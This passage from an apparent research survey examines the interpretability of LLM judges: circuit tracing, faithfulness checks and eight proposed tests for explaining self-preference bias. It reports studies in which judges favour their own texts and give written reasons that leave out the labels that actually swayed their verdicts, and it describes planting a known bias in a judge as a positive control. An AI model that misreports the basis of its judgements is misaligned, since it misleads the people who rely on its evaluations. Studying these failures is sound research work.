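Feldhus and colleagues paired texts with opposite correct ratings, such as five-star and one-star reviews. The judge rated one text at a time from 1 to 5, and they measured its expected rating, EV = Σ r · P(r), where P(r) is the probability the judge gives to rating r. For example, a judge that gives ratings 4 and 5 a probability of 0.5 each has an expected rating of 4.5.

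They traced the connections, or *edges*, along which one component reads what another has written. Gemma-3-12B has about 1.46 million candidate edges on the grammar task, far too many to patch one at a time. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of each edge from a sender S to a receiver R with gradients:

score = m · (S_clean − S_corrupted) · ∇R

∇R is the gradient of the expected rating at the receiver. The factor m is 1 if the clean text has the higher rating and −1 if it has the lower one, which stops pairs with opposite directions from cancelling out. If m = 1, the sender's activations differ by (0.5, −0.2) and the gradient is (0.8, 1.0), the score is 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20, so restoring that edge should raise the rating by about 0.20. As with gradient scores for words, one backward pass provides all the gradients, but the estimate is reliable only for small changes.

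Because a judge answers at the end of the prompt, its circuit must include edges between tokens. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that scores each edge separately at different token positions. Earlier automated methods usually summed an edge's scores across all positions, so a large positive effect at one token could cancel a large negative effect at another. An edge with small effects at many tokens could also outrank one with a large effect at a single token. In GPT-2 small, allowing for cancellation changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, while repeating the analysis on different data changed only 3.9%.

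For an edge between tokens, Feldhus and colleagues use

score = m · A · (V_clean − V_corrupted) · ∇Z

where V is the vector a head computes from the earlier token, A is the attention weight on that token, and Z is the head's output at the later one. This formula keeps the attention weight fixed, so it misses any effect of the head attending to a different token. The original method also estimates those effects.

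### How few edges restore a rating

To check the estimates, Feldhus and colleagues started from the corrupted run and restored the k highest-scoring edges to their clean values. The circuit's *faithfulness* on a pair is the share of the gap in ratings that returns:

faithfulness = (EV_restored − EV_corrupted) / (EV_clean − EV_corrupted)

Restoring at most 200 edges recovered nearly the whole gap for the median pair in 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task. Gemma-3-27B needed only five edges for helpfulness. The same number of random edges recovered almost nothing. In the four exceptions, recovery stayed near zero for Gemma-3-12B on helpfulness and reviews, rose slowly for Llama-3.1-8B on logical consistency, and peaked at about 40% for Llama-3.1-8B on reviews.

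This check matters because a component's apparent contribution can be a poor guide to its causal effect. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, calculated how much each component of two reward models added directly to the score, then patched the components to measure their causal effects. The average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. The direct calculation differs from the gradient estimate, but both are shortcuts that need testing.

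High faithfulness shows that restoring a few edges can recover the verdict, but not that the model forms its judgment there. A component restored near the end of the model already contains the results of all the clean processing before it. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the five-edge result to a few edges in deep layers, so those edges may only pass on a judgment made in earlier layers.

The way researchers restore edges can also inflate a circuit's apparent accuracy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu et al., 2026) compared keeping only the selected edges with keeping every outgoing edge of the components where those edges start. The looser test raised apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

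### A shared core for ratings and yes-or-no answers

Feldhus and colleagues traced a second circuit for each task, using the same texts but asking for a label such as "Yes" or "No" instead of a rating. They call the part that the two circuits share the *Latent Evaluator*, or shared core. In their account, the core forms a judgment on a continuous scale, and separate late components turn that judgment into a number or a word. If these components distort the judgment, a judge can give inconsistent verdicts on the same text. For example, Gemma-3-12B rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The inconsistency is mild, since 3 is the middle of the scale.

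The layers where the circuits overlap partly support this account. For similarity judgments, the rating and yes-or-no circuits overlapped about as much as circuits for different rating tasks did in the middle layers, but less in the final layers. The attention heads for grammar in Gemma-3-12B fit the account less well. The three shared heads are in the last three of the model's 48 layers, while eight of the nine heads specific to ratings are in layers 6 to 26, so some format-specific processing seems to start long before the final layers.

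The most direct test copied the core's activations from a prompt with a high rating into a yes-or-no prompt that would have received a negative answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, this made the answer positive for at least 99% of pairs on every task except reviews, where it worked for 66%. The model answered "Yes" or an equivalent label and never "5", so the copied activations didn't simply make it output a high number. In the other four models, copying the activations changed more than half the answers in only 2 of 19 combinations of model and task.

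Feldhus and colleagues attribute these failures mostly to the late components. They suggest that the copied judgment can't single out one answer when there are three possible labels, as in the logical consistency task. But Qwen2.5-14B changed only 5% of its answers about similarity, where the choice was yes or no. The researchers acknowledge that the core's activations may themselves depend on the format.

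Their steering results also fit this possibility, since a direction that means "give a high number" would transfer between rating tasks but not between formats. In Qwen2.5-7B, a direction from grammar ratings raised the average rating for logical consistency from 2.75 to 4.94. However, a direction from yes-or-no answers about similarity lowered similarity ratings from 2.86 to 2.08, when it should have raised them if both formats used the same internal scale. The transfer test therefore supports a common judgment well in Qwen2.5-7B, but a common judgment is much less certain in the other models.

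If late components distort a good judgment, reading the judgment directly from the core should give better ratings. One test of this used a single learned direction to read the judgment on three datasets with human labels. The ordinary expected rating, which is an average over the output probabilities, agreed with people better than the learned direction did in 13 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, and it is much easier to calculate.

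### Removing the shared core

Feldhus and colleagues then tested whether the core is specific to judging by setting the output of its components to zero and asking the model knowledge questions. Removing several MLPs will damage almost any ability, so for comparison they also removed random sets with the same number of attention heads and MLPs. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B, whose core contains one head and nine MLPs.

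| Questions | Intact model | Core removed | Random set removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 78% | 48% | 20% |
| Abstract algebra | 56% | 25% | 21% |
| Physics | 53% | 38% | 23% |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 67% | 58% | 47% |
| CREAK (true or false) | 82% | 84% | 48% |

Removing the core did less damage on every test than removing a random set. But this comparison is a weak test, because the random removals left the model at or below chance on all of them (25% on the first three and 50% on the last two). Without its core, the model still lost 30 points on clinical knowledge and did no better than guessing at algebra. The random sets also came from the whole network outside the core, so they may have included early MLPs that many abilities depend on. A better control would match the depth of the removed components as well.

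The abstract attributes the collapse in judging to zeroing the core, but the experiment described in the appendix instead replaced the core's edges one by one with values from the opposite text. On every rating task tested, judging held up until a certain number of edges had been replaced, then collapsed. Values from an opposite text should push the rating in the wrong direction, so the collapse doesn't show that judging is more vulnerable than knowledge. Zeroing the core during both judging and knowledge tasks would give a fair comparison.

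Gemma-3-12B was an exception even by the study's own standard. Removing its core lowered accuracy on clinical knowledge from 79% to 18%, while removing random sets lowered it to 56%. Removing only the core's three attention heads lowered it to 63%, while removing three random heads had no effect. Removing the same three heads barely changed accuracy when the model completed factual sentences without a list of possible answers (60.3% before and 60.0% after). These heads may therefore help the model choose between listed answers rather than recall facts.

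The core may also do general work that most tasks need. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) traced circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions. With the standard gradient method, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit. The circuits for different tasks consisted mostly of the same MLPs. The judges' cores are also mostly MLPs, and those of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-3-27B consist entirely of them. In Qwen2.5-7B, circuits for StrategyQA included 76% to 90% of the core. Feldhus and colleagues suggest that these questions also require evaluation, but the core could equally be helping with many kinds of short answer.

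### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a perfectly faithful circuit may not be the only one that explains a behaviour, a problem known as *non-identifiability*. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its output perfectly. These circuits had an average of 536 valid interpretations each as a series of logic gates. For example, XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which give the same answers through different intermediate steps.

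Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number. These networks are tiny compared with a judge, but Makou and colleagues found a similar problem in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They extracted 75 circuits for copying a sequence of tokens, using common tokens for some and rare ones for others. The circuits had different edges but worked on each other's inputs, so they appeared to perform the same computation.

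Different circuits can also reflect different mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) traced circuits for variants of the same task, and each circuit worked on the other's variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. Comparing edges can't show whether different circuits reflect different mechanisms, so researchers also need to test each circuit on the other's inputs.

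Feldhus and colleagues checked how much their circuits changed with the data, the prompt and the tracing method. Overlap in the table is the number of edges two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Random circuits overlapped by less than 7%.

| What changed | Overlap of edges |
|---|---|
| Different halves of the data | 22–78% |
| Reworded instruction | 54–75% |
| Reworded instruction and renamed labels in the prompt | 42–56% |
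| Different rule for calculating gradients | 20–60% |
| ACDC, which tests edges individually instead of using gradients | 2–3% |

The circuits are clearly not random, but the method that differs most from the original gives the least similar results. The ACDC comparison used only ten pairs of texts from one task, which may explain part of the disagreement. Agreement was higher on components, which overlapped by 16% for Qwen2.5-7B and 31% for Gemma-3-12B. Li and Subramani also found that circuits depend heavily on the method used to find them. Circuits for the same task from two gradient-based methods overlapped by 23%, while circuits for different tasks from a single method overlapped by 56%.

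The transfer and steering experiments are stronger checks than overlap because they test what the circuit does, but they still don't single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that this may not matter if an explanation successfully predicts or controls behaviour. Someone who only wants more consistent ratings may not need a unique circuit. But someone who wants to know whether a judge recognises its own writing or just finds the wording familiar may not be able to tell from the circuit, because the same circuit might fit both interpretations.

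After finding a circuit's components, researchers still have to work out what each one does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 84 small transformers whose circuits and component roles were already known. The best agent chose the correct role from five broad categories for 79% of components, but the highest score for describing a component's specific role was only 0.59 out of 1. The stronger agents usually proposed reasonable hypotheses but had more trouble testing them. Newer models may well do better.

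### Pairs for a test of self-preference

Finding a self-preference circuit requires two texts with the same content, length and quality but different authors, and a judge that still scores them differently. The pairs that Feldhus and colleagues used differ in quality and often in subject. Even if the judge had written one text in each pair, patching would not reveal a self-preference circuit, because it would mainly find the components that process those differences.

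The method subtracts activations token by token, so both texts must have exactly the same number of tokens, which is difficult to arrange. Even when the lengths match, the tenth token might be a name in one summary and a verb in the other. Haklay and colleagues group tokens into labelled spans, such as the first summary, the second summary and the question. This lets researchers combine results from prompts of different lengths, but it doesn't align the wording within a pair.

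Researchers could search a large collection for pairs of summaries that happen to match. If 5% of pairs have equal token counts and 20% of those are equally good, only 100 of 10,000 pairs would remain, even before checking that both summaries report the same facts. Rewriting summaries could produce more matches but would add the rewriter's style. Changing only the stated author gives nearly perfect pairs, but it tests only how the model responds to that label.

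Well-matched pairs also produce a smaller effect to trace. If a good and a bad review differ by 3 rating points, an error of 0.1 points changes the circuit's faithfulness by about 3 percentage points. If two equally good summaries differ by only 0.2 points because of self-preference, the same error changes it by 50 percentage points. Researchers would need either many more pairs or a selection of pairs with a large effect, with the circuit then confirmed on new pairs.

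Two texts by different authors will differ in wording, and a judge may respond to that difference regardless of who wrote them. Researchers could trace the same judge on a second set of pairs, in which other models wrote both texts. Components that matter for both sets probably process style in general. Those that matter only when the judge wrote one of the texts are better candidates for self-preference. If both sets also had the same differences in perplexity, familiar wording would be a less likely explanation for why those components matter.

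## What an explanation must show to count as evidence of a bias mechanism

A component that affects a verdict only when the judge wrote one of the texts is a good candidate for a cause of self-preference. But the explanation that a judge favours its own summaries because their wording is familiar to it combines several claims, and evidence for one doesn't establish the others. The table lists eight claims and a result that would refute each.

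| Test | Claim | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Matched control | The judge prefers its own text more than an equally good text by another author | The substitute gets the same preference score |
| 2. Difference | The judge's own texts have more of the feature than other texts do | Other texts have just as much of it |
| 3. Two-way change | Adding only this feature raises a text's score, and removing only this feature lowers it | The score stays the same, or both edits move it in the same direction |
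| 4. Quality | The change in score is not a response to quality | People or uninvolved judges change their preferences by as much |
| 5. Internal variable | Removing something inside the judge weakens the preference, and inserting it creates one | Random changes of the same size work equally well |
| 6. Correct judgements | The judge's correct choices survive the removal | The removal reverses deserved choices as often as undeserved ones |
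| 7. Size | The effect accounts for a stated share of the bias | The effect is much smaller than that share |
| 8. Prediction | The explanation predicts new choices better than its rivals do | A rival, such as length, predicts them equally well |

The matched control and the quality test together show that the judge favours its own text by more than the text deserves. This is enough for researchers to call the preference a bias, even if they don't know its cause. The difference and two-way tests identify a cause in the text. To claim a mechanism, researchers must also find a cause inside the judge, which depends on the tests of an internal variable and of correct judgements. The size and prediction tests show how much of the bias the mechanism explains and whether something else explains it equally well.

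Not every user needs all eight. A company that only wants a fairer benchmark can stop once it knows which feature of the texts to control for.

### Preferences that a control removes

Some large preferences disappear once researchers compare them with other judges' ratings of the same texts. In the unlabelled part of *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections of story elements 1.09 points higher than other models' selections on a seven-point scale. This was the largest gap among the ten judges, but nearly all the others also rated Kimi's selections among the best. Grok 4.3 rated its own selections 0.67 points lower than other models' selections.

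A preference on one task may also be absent on another. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) examined whether models reject good corrections to their own drafts. In a pilot with GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the models accepted 44.3% of good corrections when the prompt described the draft as their own and 43.5% when it described the draft as another model's. The margin of error was about 9.5 percentage points, so the pilot could easily have missed a moderate bias. Two further pilots used drafts the models had actually written and also found no sign of self-preference.

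Text quality can also become a confound when researchers train a model to test an explanation. When Panickssery and colleagues trained models to recognise their own summaries, the training might have improved the summaries and so made them easier to pick out. The researchers checked and found a slight preference against the summaries written after training, so improved quality is an unlikely explanation.

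### A judge that values concision and writes concisely

Suppose brevity adds 0.50 to the preference score a judge gives a summary, and the judge's own summaries are all short. Brevity passes the difference test if other models write longer summaries. It also passes the two-way test, because lengthening a summary lowers its score whoever wrote it. The result of the matched control depends on the length of the substitutes. Long substitutes would score 0.50 lower than the judge's own summaries, while equally short ones would score the same.

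This preference is a bias only to the extent that it exceeds people's own preference for short summaries. If people also prefer them by 0.50, the judge has no length bias, but if people prefer them by only 0.20, it has a length bias of 0.30. This bias helps the judge's own summaries, but it helps every other short summary just as much. Calling it self-preference would suggest hiding who wrote each summary, which would change nothing, whereas comparing summaries of equal length would remove the problem.

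### A feature that stands in for correctness

A judge that can't check the mathematics in an answer may look for worked steps instead. Suppose 80% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones show their steps. When a correct answer is paired with an incorrect one, only the correct answer has steps in 48% of pairs, and only the incorrect one does in 8%. A judge that picks the answer with steps, and guesses when both or neither have them, will be right 70% of the time.

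Adding steps raises an answer's score and removing them lowers it, so the feature passes the two-way test. But it fails the test of correct judgements, because the judge's accuracy would fall to 50% if researchers made it ignore steps.

The judge can still rely on steps too heavily. When only one answer has steps, that answer is six times as likely as the other to be correct, which justifies log-odds of ln 6, or 1.79, in its favor. Suppose the judge also notices a possible mistake in that answer, which should lower the log-odds by 2. If the judge gives steps their proper weight, the total is −0.21 and it rejects the answer. If it gives them a weight of 3, the excess of 1.21 is the bias, and it raises the total to +1, so the judge accepts the answer.

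A judge's preference for answers that show their steps could easily look like self-preference if the judge shows steps in all its own answers, right or wrong. Its wrong answers would then beat many correct ones. Other models' wrong answers would do equally well if they showed their steps, so the answers substituted for the judge's own in the matched control need to show steps too.

### Why both directions matter

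Testing an explanation only by adding the proposed feature to a text, or only by removing it, can give a false result. When He and colleagues tested their best explainer on the reward model FsfairX, adding the feature raised the score in 65% of cases and removing it lowered the score in 59%. Only 48% of the explanations passed both tests.

Xu and colleagues found that two opposite edits can both lower a judge's score. Llama-3.1-8B gave an answer a lower score when a note said most reviewers had disliked it, as expected. But its average score also fell, on all nine benchmarks, when the note said most reviewers had found the answer helpful. Testing only the unfavourable note would have suggested that the judge follows the majority.

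The size of an effect can also depend on whether the cue is favourable or unfavourable. Across seven judges, unfavourable cues lowered scores by an average of 0.36 to 0.94 points on a ten-point scale, while the types of favourable cue that raised scores raised them by only 0.02 to 0.24. A study that tested only favourable cues would have found almost no bias in the strongest judges.

### Causal mediation in numbers

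*Causal mediation analysis* measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called the *mediator*. In research on self-preference, the cause is whether the judge wrote the text, and the mediator could be an internal signal of familiarity.

Suppose a judge separately compares its own summary and an equally good substitute with the same rival. It gives its own summary a preference score of 0.90 and the substitute 0.40. Researchers then rerun both comparisons with the values of the familiarity signal swapped.

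| Summary the judge reads | Source of the familiarity signal | Preference score |
|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 0.90 |
| Own | Substitute | 0.60 |
| Substitute | Own | 0.70 |
| Substitute | Substitute | 0.40 |

If Y(t, m) is the score for text t with the signal from text m, then

total effect = Y(own, own) − Y(substitute, substitute) = 0.50

indirect effect = Y(own, own) − Y(own, substitute) = 0.30

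direct effect = Y(own, substitute) − Y(substitute, substitute) = 0.20

The indirect effect passes through the familiarity signal, and the direct effect takes some other route. The signal accounts for 0.30 of the 0.50, or 60% of the self-preference. It would account for only 33% of the whole 0.90, but that total includes the substitute's 0.40, which has nothing to do with authorship. Anyone reporting a share of the bias needs to state which total they used.

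In this example, inserting the signal raises the substitute's score from 0.40 to 0.70, which matches the size of the effect of removing it. If the score rose only to 0.45, inserting the signal would account for 10% of the self-preference and removing it for 60%. Familiarity would then matter mainly in combination with something else in the judge's own summary, and no single percentage would describe its role.

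The calculation also assumes that the signal carries only familiarity. If the same activations represent clarity, some of the 0.30 may come from clarity.

A regression doesn't measure the quantities in the two middle rows of the table. *Who Judges Matters* never set familiarity to a chosen value, so the 61% fall in its family coefficient isn't an indirect effect of this kind.

### Removing recognition from a judge

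No published study appears to have removed a recognition direction from a judge's activations and then measured self-preference on unlabelled text. Ackerman and Panickssery removed such a direction but measured claims of authorship. *Manipulating self preference in LLMs* steers self-preference directly, using a judge that chooses between summaries of 1,000 news articles. Its vectors, like those of Barzdukas and colleagues, were built from a judge's preferences. Changing preferences with these vectors can't show that recognition causes self-preference, because the vectors weren't built from recognition.

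The missing experiment could work as follows:

1. Find the direction by asking the judge which texts it wrote, using texts by other chat models, not people, for comparison.
2. Remove the direction and confirm that the judge can no longer recognise its own texts when asked.
3. With the direction still removed, have the judge compare unlabelled texts for quality, and measure how far its self-preference falls relative to matched substitutes.
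4. Repeat the comparison with random directions of the same size, and with pairs in which the judge wrote neither text.

If recognition causes self-preference, removing it should shrink the excess over the substitutes without changing the verdicts on other authors' texts. If recognition disappears and the excess doesn't change, the kind of recognition that the judge can report isn't the cause. The excess could still come from familiar wording or from information about authorship that the judge can't report.

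Even removing a bias perfectly might reverse a few correct choices. Suppose a judge underrates its own summary, giving it −0.20 for quality, and a bias of 0.40 raises the total to +0.20. If the summary really is better, the verdict is right only because of the bias, and removing the bias makes it wrong. The test of correct judgements should therefore allow for some reversals. An explanation fails the test only if correct choices reverse about as readily as incorrect ones that started with the same preference score.

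### Predictions that rivals also make

A successful prediction supports an explanation only if rival explanations predict a different result. Mahbub and Feng found a correlation of 0.63 between a judge's recognition of its own answer and its preference for it, on pairs where that answer was wrong. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, found a closer relationship when they asked 18 configurations of recent models which text in a pair was their own and which they preferred. Recognition explained 61% to 89% of the variation in self-preference, depending on the type of text.

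However, models may label whichever text they prefer as their own, as they seemed to in the experiments by Davidson and colleagues. St. Amand and colleagues found more evidence of this. In their study, models recognised their own texts almost perfectly against much weaker writers, but did worse than chance against stronger ones. Preference doesn't explain all of the results, since estimated accuracy against a writer of equal ability was still above chance for 21 of 23 configurations. A better test would use cases where recognition and preference would lead to different answers, such as when a judge rates its own text poorly.

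Pombal and colleagues also tested length as an alternative explanation to perplexity and recognition, and found that self-preference grew with output length on medical conversations and code. They suggest that longer outputs are harder to evaluate. Difficulty alone would also increase errors on other models' outputs, so it can't fully explain why judges favour their own.

Xu and colleagues used the judge's activations along their bias directions to predict whether a cue would lower an answer's score by at least one point. On three benchmarks that they had not used to find the directions, the AUC was 0.82, compared with 0.63 for a language model that read only the text. Detecting whether an unfavourable cue was present was much easier, with an AUC of about 0.97, so the activations contained information about many cues that didn't change the score. The text-only model is a fairly weak baseline,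 however, because it had no access to the judge's activations. A predictor based on the judge's uncertainty would be a stronger baseline.

### A judge's written reasons

Suppose a judge writes that it chose its own summary because it was "clearer and more complete". This reason refers to features of the text, so researchers can test it like any other explanation. If the other summary contains more of the facts, the reason is wrong. If the judge's own summary contains more, researchers can delete a fact from it and see whether the judge's preference score for it falls.

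Recent experiments give little reason to trust a model's own explanations without testing them. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached invented dates and authors to texts, and the model judges favoured those labelled as recent or human-written. When explaining their choices, the judges didn't mention the labels and instead praised qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

In 2026, Marioriyad and colleagues extended this work to six judges and six kinds of label. The kind closest to self-preference identified the writer of the text as a human or a language model. These labels affected verdicts, but judges rarely mentioned them in more than 2% of their reasons.

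How often the reasons mentioned a label also depended on the task. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-235B, the two judges that often cited the invented dates on factual questions, did so in 0% and 5% of their reasons on creative writing. Swapping the dates still changed how often they chose the first text by 31 and 29 percentage points. An auditor who tested these judges only on factual questions would have greatly overestimated how often their reasons reveal the dates' influence on creative writing.

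A mention of a cue doesn't show that the cue affected the verdict. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) studied how citations in an answer influence newer judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When these judges preferred the answer with citations, they described it as better supported or easier to verify. But they sometimes mentioned the citations when they called a tie. The study distinguishes noticing a cue (*cue perception*) from being influenced by it (*cue use*), and treats written reasons only as supporting evidence.

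Reasons that leave out a label may also be incomplete rather than false. An "expert" label could make a text seem clearer to the judge, which then chooses it for its clarity. The judge's stated reason would include the mediator (perceived clarity) but omit the cause (the label).

*Faithful or Fabricated?* proposes a more thorough test. Researchers give the judge the same texts with no labels, true labels, swapped labels, placebo labels, and labels revealed only after the verdict, and measure how the verdicts and reasons change. A label revealed after the verdict can't have caused it, so if the reasons change to fit that label, they are at least partly made up.

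Written reasons are still an easy source of hypotheses. For example, the reason "clearer and more complete" suggests two features to edit. But a fluent explanation isn't evidence for any of the eight claims until someone tests it.

### Planting a known bias

Researchers also need to know whether their method can find a bias at all. In a *positive control*, they train a known bias, such as a preference for answers with semicolons, into a copy of the judge. Colleagues who don't know what the bias is then apply the method and report what they find.

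Researchers who test an explanation method on biased copies of a model should also test it on unbiased copies. If the method reports a preference for semicolons in 9 of 10 biased copies and 1 of 10 unbiased ones, a positive result is nine times as likely when the bias is present. If it reports the preference in 6 of the 10 unbiased copies, a positive result is only 1.5 times as likely when the bias is present, which makes it very weak evidence.

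Researchers have run partial versions of this check. For example, Reber and colleagues used planted typing errors, and Khan and colleagues used known circuits. Neither group planted a bias in a judge.

St. Amand and colleagues came closer to evidence of a mechanism by training three models to recognise their own texts and then having them rank answers from AlpacaEval. After training on pairs of chatbot answers, GPT-OSS 20B moved its own answers up by an average of 0.76 places and Qwen 3.0 30B by 0.45. Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower in five of seven training conditions.

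The researchers also trained models to claim another model's texts as their own. After this training, GPT-OSS 20B ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher, and Qwen ranked those of GPT-OSS 120B 0.33 places higher. The researchers argue that models prefer the texts they have learned to claim, and that greater sensitivity to style doesn't fully explain this preference.

As with the recognition training of GPT-3.5, the models may instead have learned to pick the target's texts regardless of the question. The ranking task looked quite different from the training task, so a simple habit of answering "1" or "2" is unlikely. To test the alternative further, researchers could train a model to pick out the same texts as "written by author K". If the texts' rankings rose equally, the effect would not require the model to claim authorship.

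These models would make good test cases for probes, steering vectors and feature discovery, because researchers know which texts the training favoured. St. Amand and colleagues studied only behaviour, but they released their training code and data.

A planted bias may be easier to find than a natural one. Brief training on one narrow task could create a single strong direction, while an ordinary preference may develop from many weak influences over months of training. Failing to find a planted bias is therefore strong evidence against a method, while finding one is only modest evidence for it.

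### Existing studies against the eight tests

In the table below, "yes" means the results support the claim, "part" means they support it only for some cases or through a weak test, and "no" means they contradict it. A dash means the study did not test the claim. The numbers refer to the eight tests at the start of the section.

| Study | Main result | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
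| Roytburg and colleagues | 28 of 54 results show a significant excess over substitutes | Part | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Pombal and colleagues | Judges wrongly pass their own outputs more often than others' | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | Part |
| *Who Judges Matters* | Adding log-probabilities cuts the family coefficient by 61% | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – | Part | – |
| Wedgwood and colleagues | gpt-5.1 chooses OpenAI's responses 12 points more often than people do | Part | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
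| Chen and colleagues | Restyling both answers cuts one judge's bias from 18.7 points to 7.2 | Part | – | Part | Part | – | – | Part | – |
| Mahbub and Feng | Changing two words makes judges reject more of their own wrong answers | Part | – | Part | Yes | – | Part | – | – |
| Panickssery and colleagues | Recognition training raises self-preference from 0.43 to 0.97 | No | – | Part | – | – | – | – | – |
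| *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* | A label naming the judge as author raises ratings by 0.43 points | No | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| He and colleagues | 48% of the best explainer's proposals pass both edits | – | – | Part | – | – | – | – | – |
| Ackerman and Panickssery | Removing a vector lowers claims of authorship | – | Part | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Barzdukas and colleagues | Vectors reverse up to 97% of undeserved choices | Part | – | – | – | Part | No | – | – |
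| Xu and colleagues | Adding a vector reproduces a cue's effect, and subtracting it undoes the effect | Yes | – | Part | Yes | Part | Part | – | Part |
| Feldhus and colleagues | At most 200 connections restore most ratings | – | – | – | – | Part | – | – | – |

The study by Panickssery and colleagues gets a "no" for the matched control because Roytburg and colleagues later found that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured the substitutes over their own losing summaries. The label study also gets a "no" because its judges showed no overall self-preference without labels. Its two "yes" marks apply to the effect of the label, which changed the ratings of identical selections.

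Xu and colleagues get the most marks, but they studied cues such as reviewers' opinions rather than self-preference. They get only "part" for an internal variable because they say that only a mediation test could show whether judges normally use the directions they found. Feldhus and colleagues traced connections that carry verdicts in general, including fair ones.

Marks from different rows can't be combined to complete the chain. For example, Roytburg and colleagues found some of the clearest self-preference in Qwen2.5-72B on maths and exam questions, while the recognition vector comes from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and has never been linked to a preference. Completing the chain would require running the tests on one judge with the same texts.
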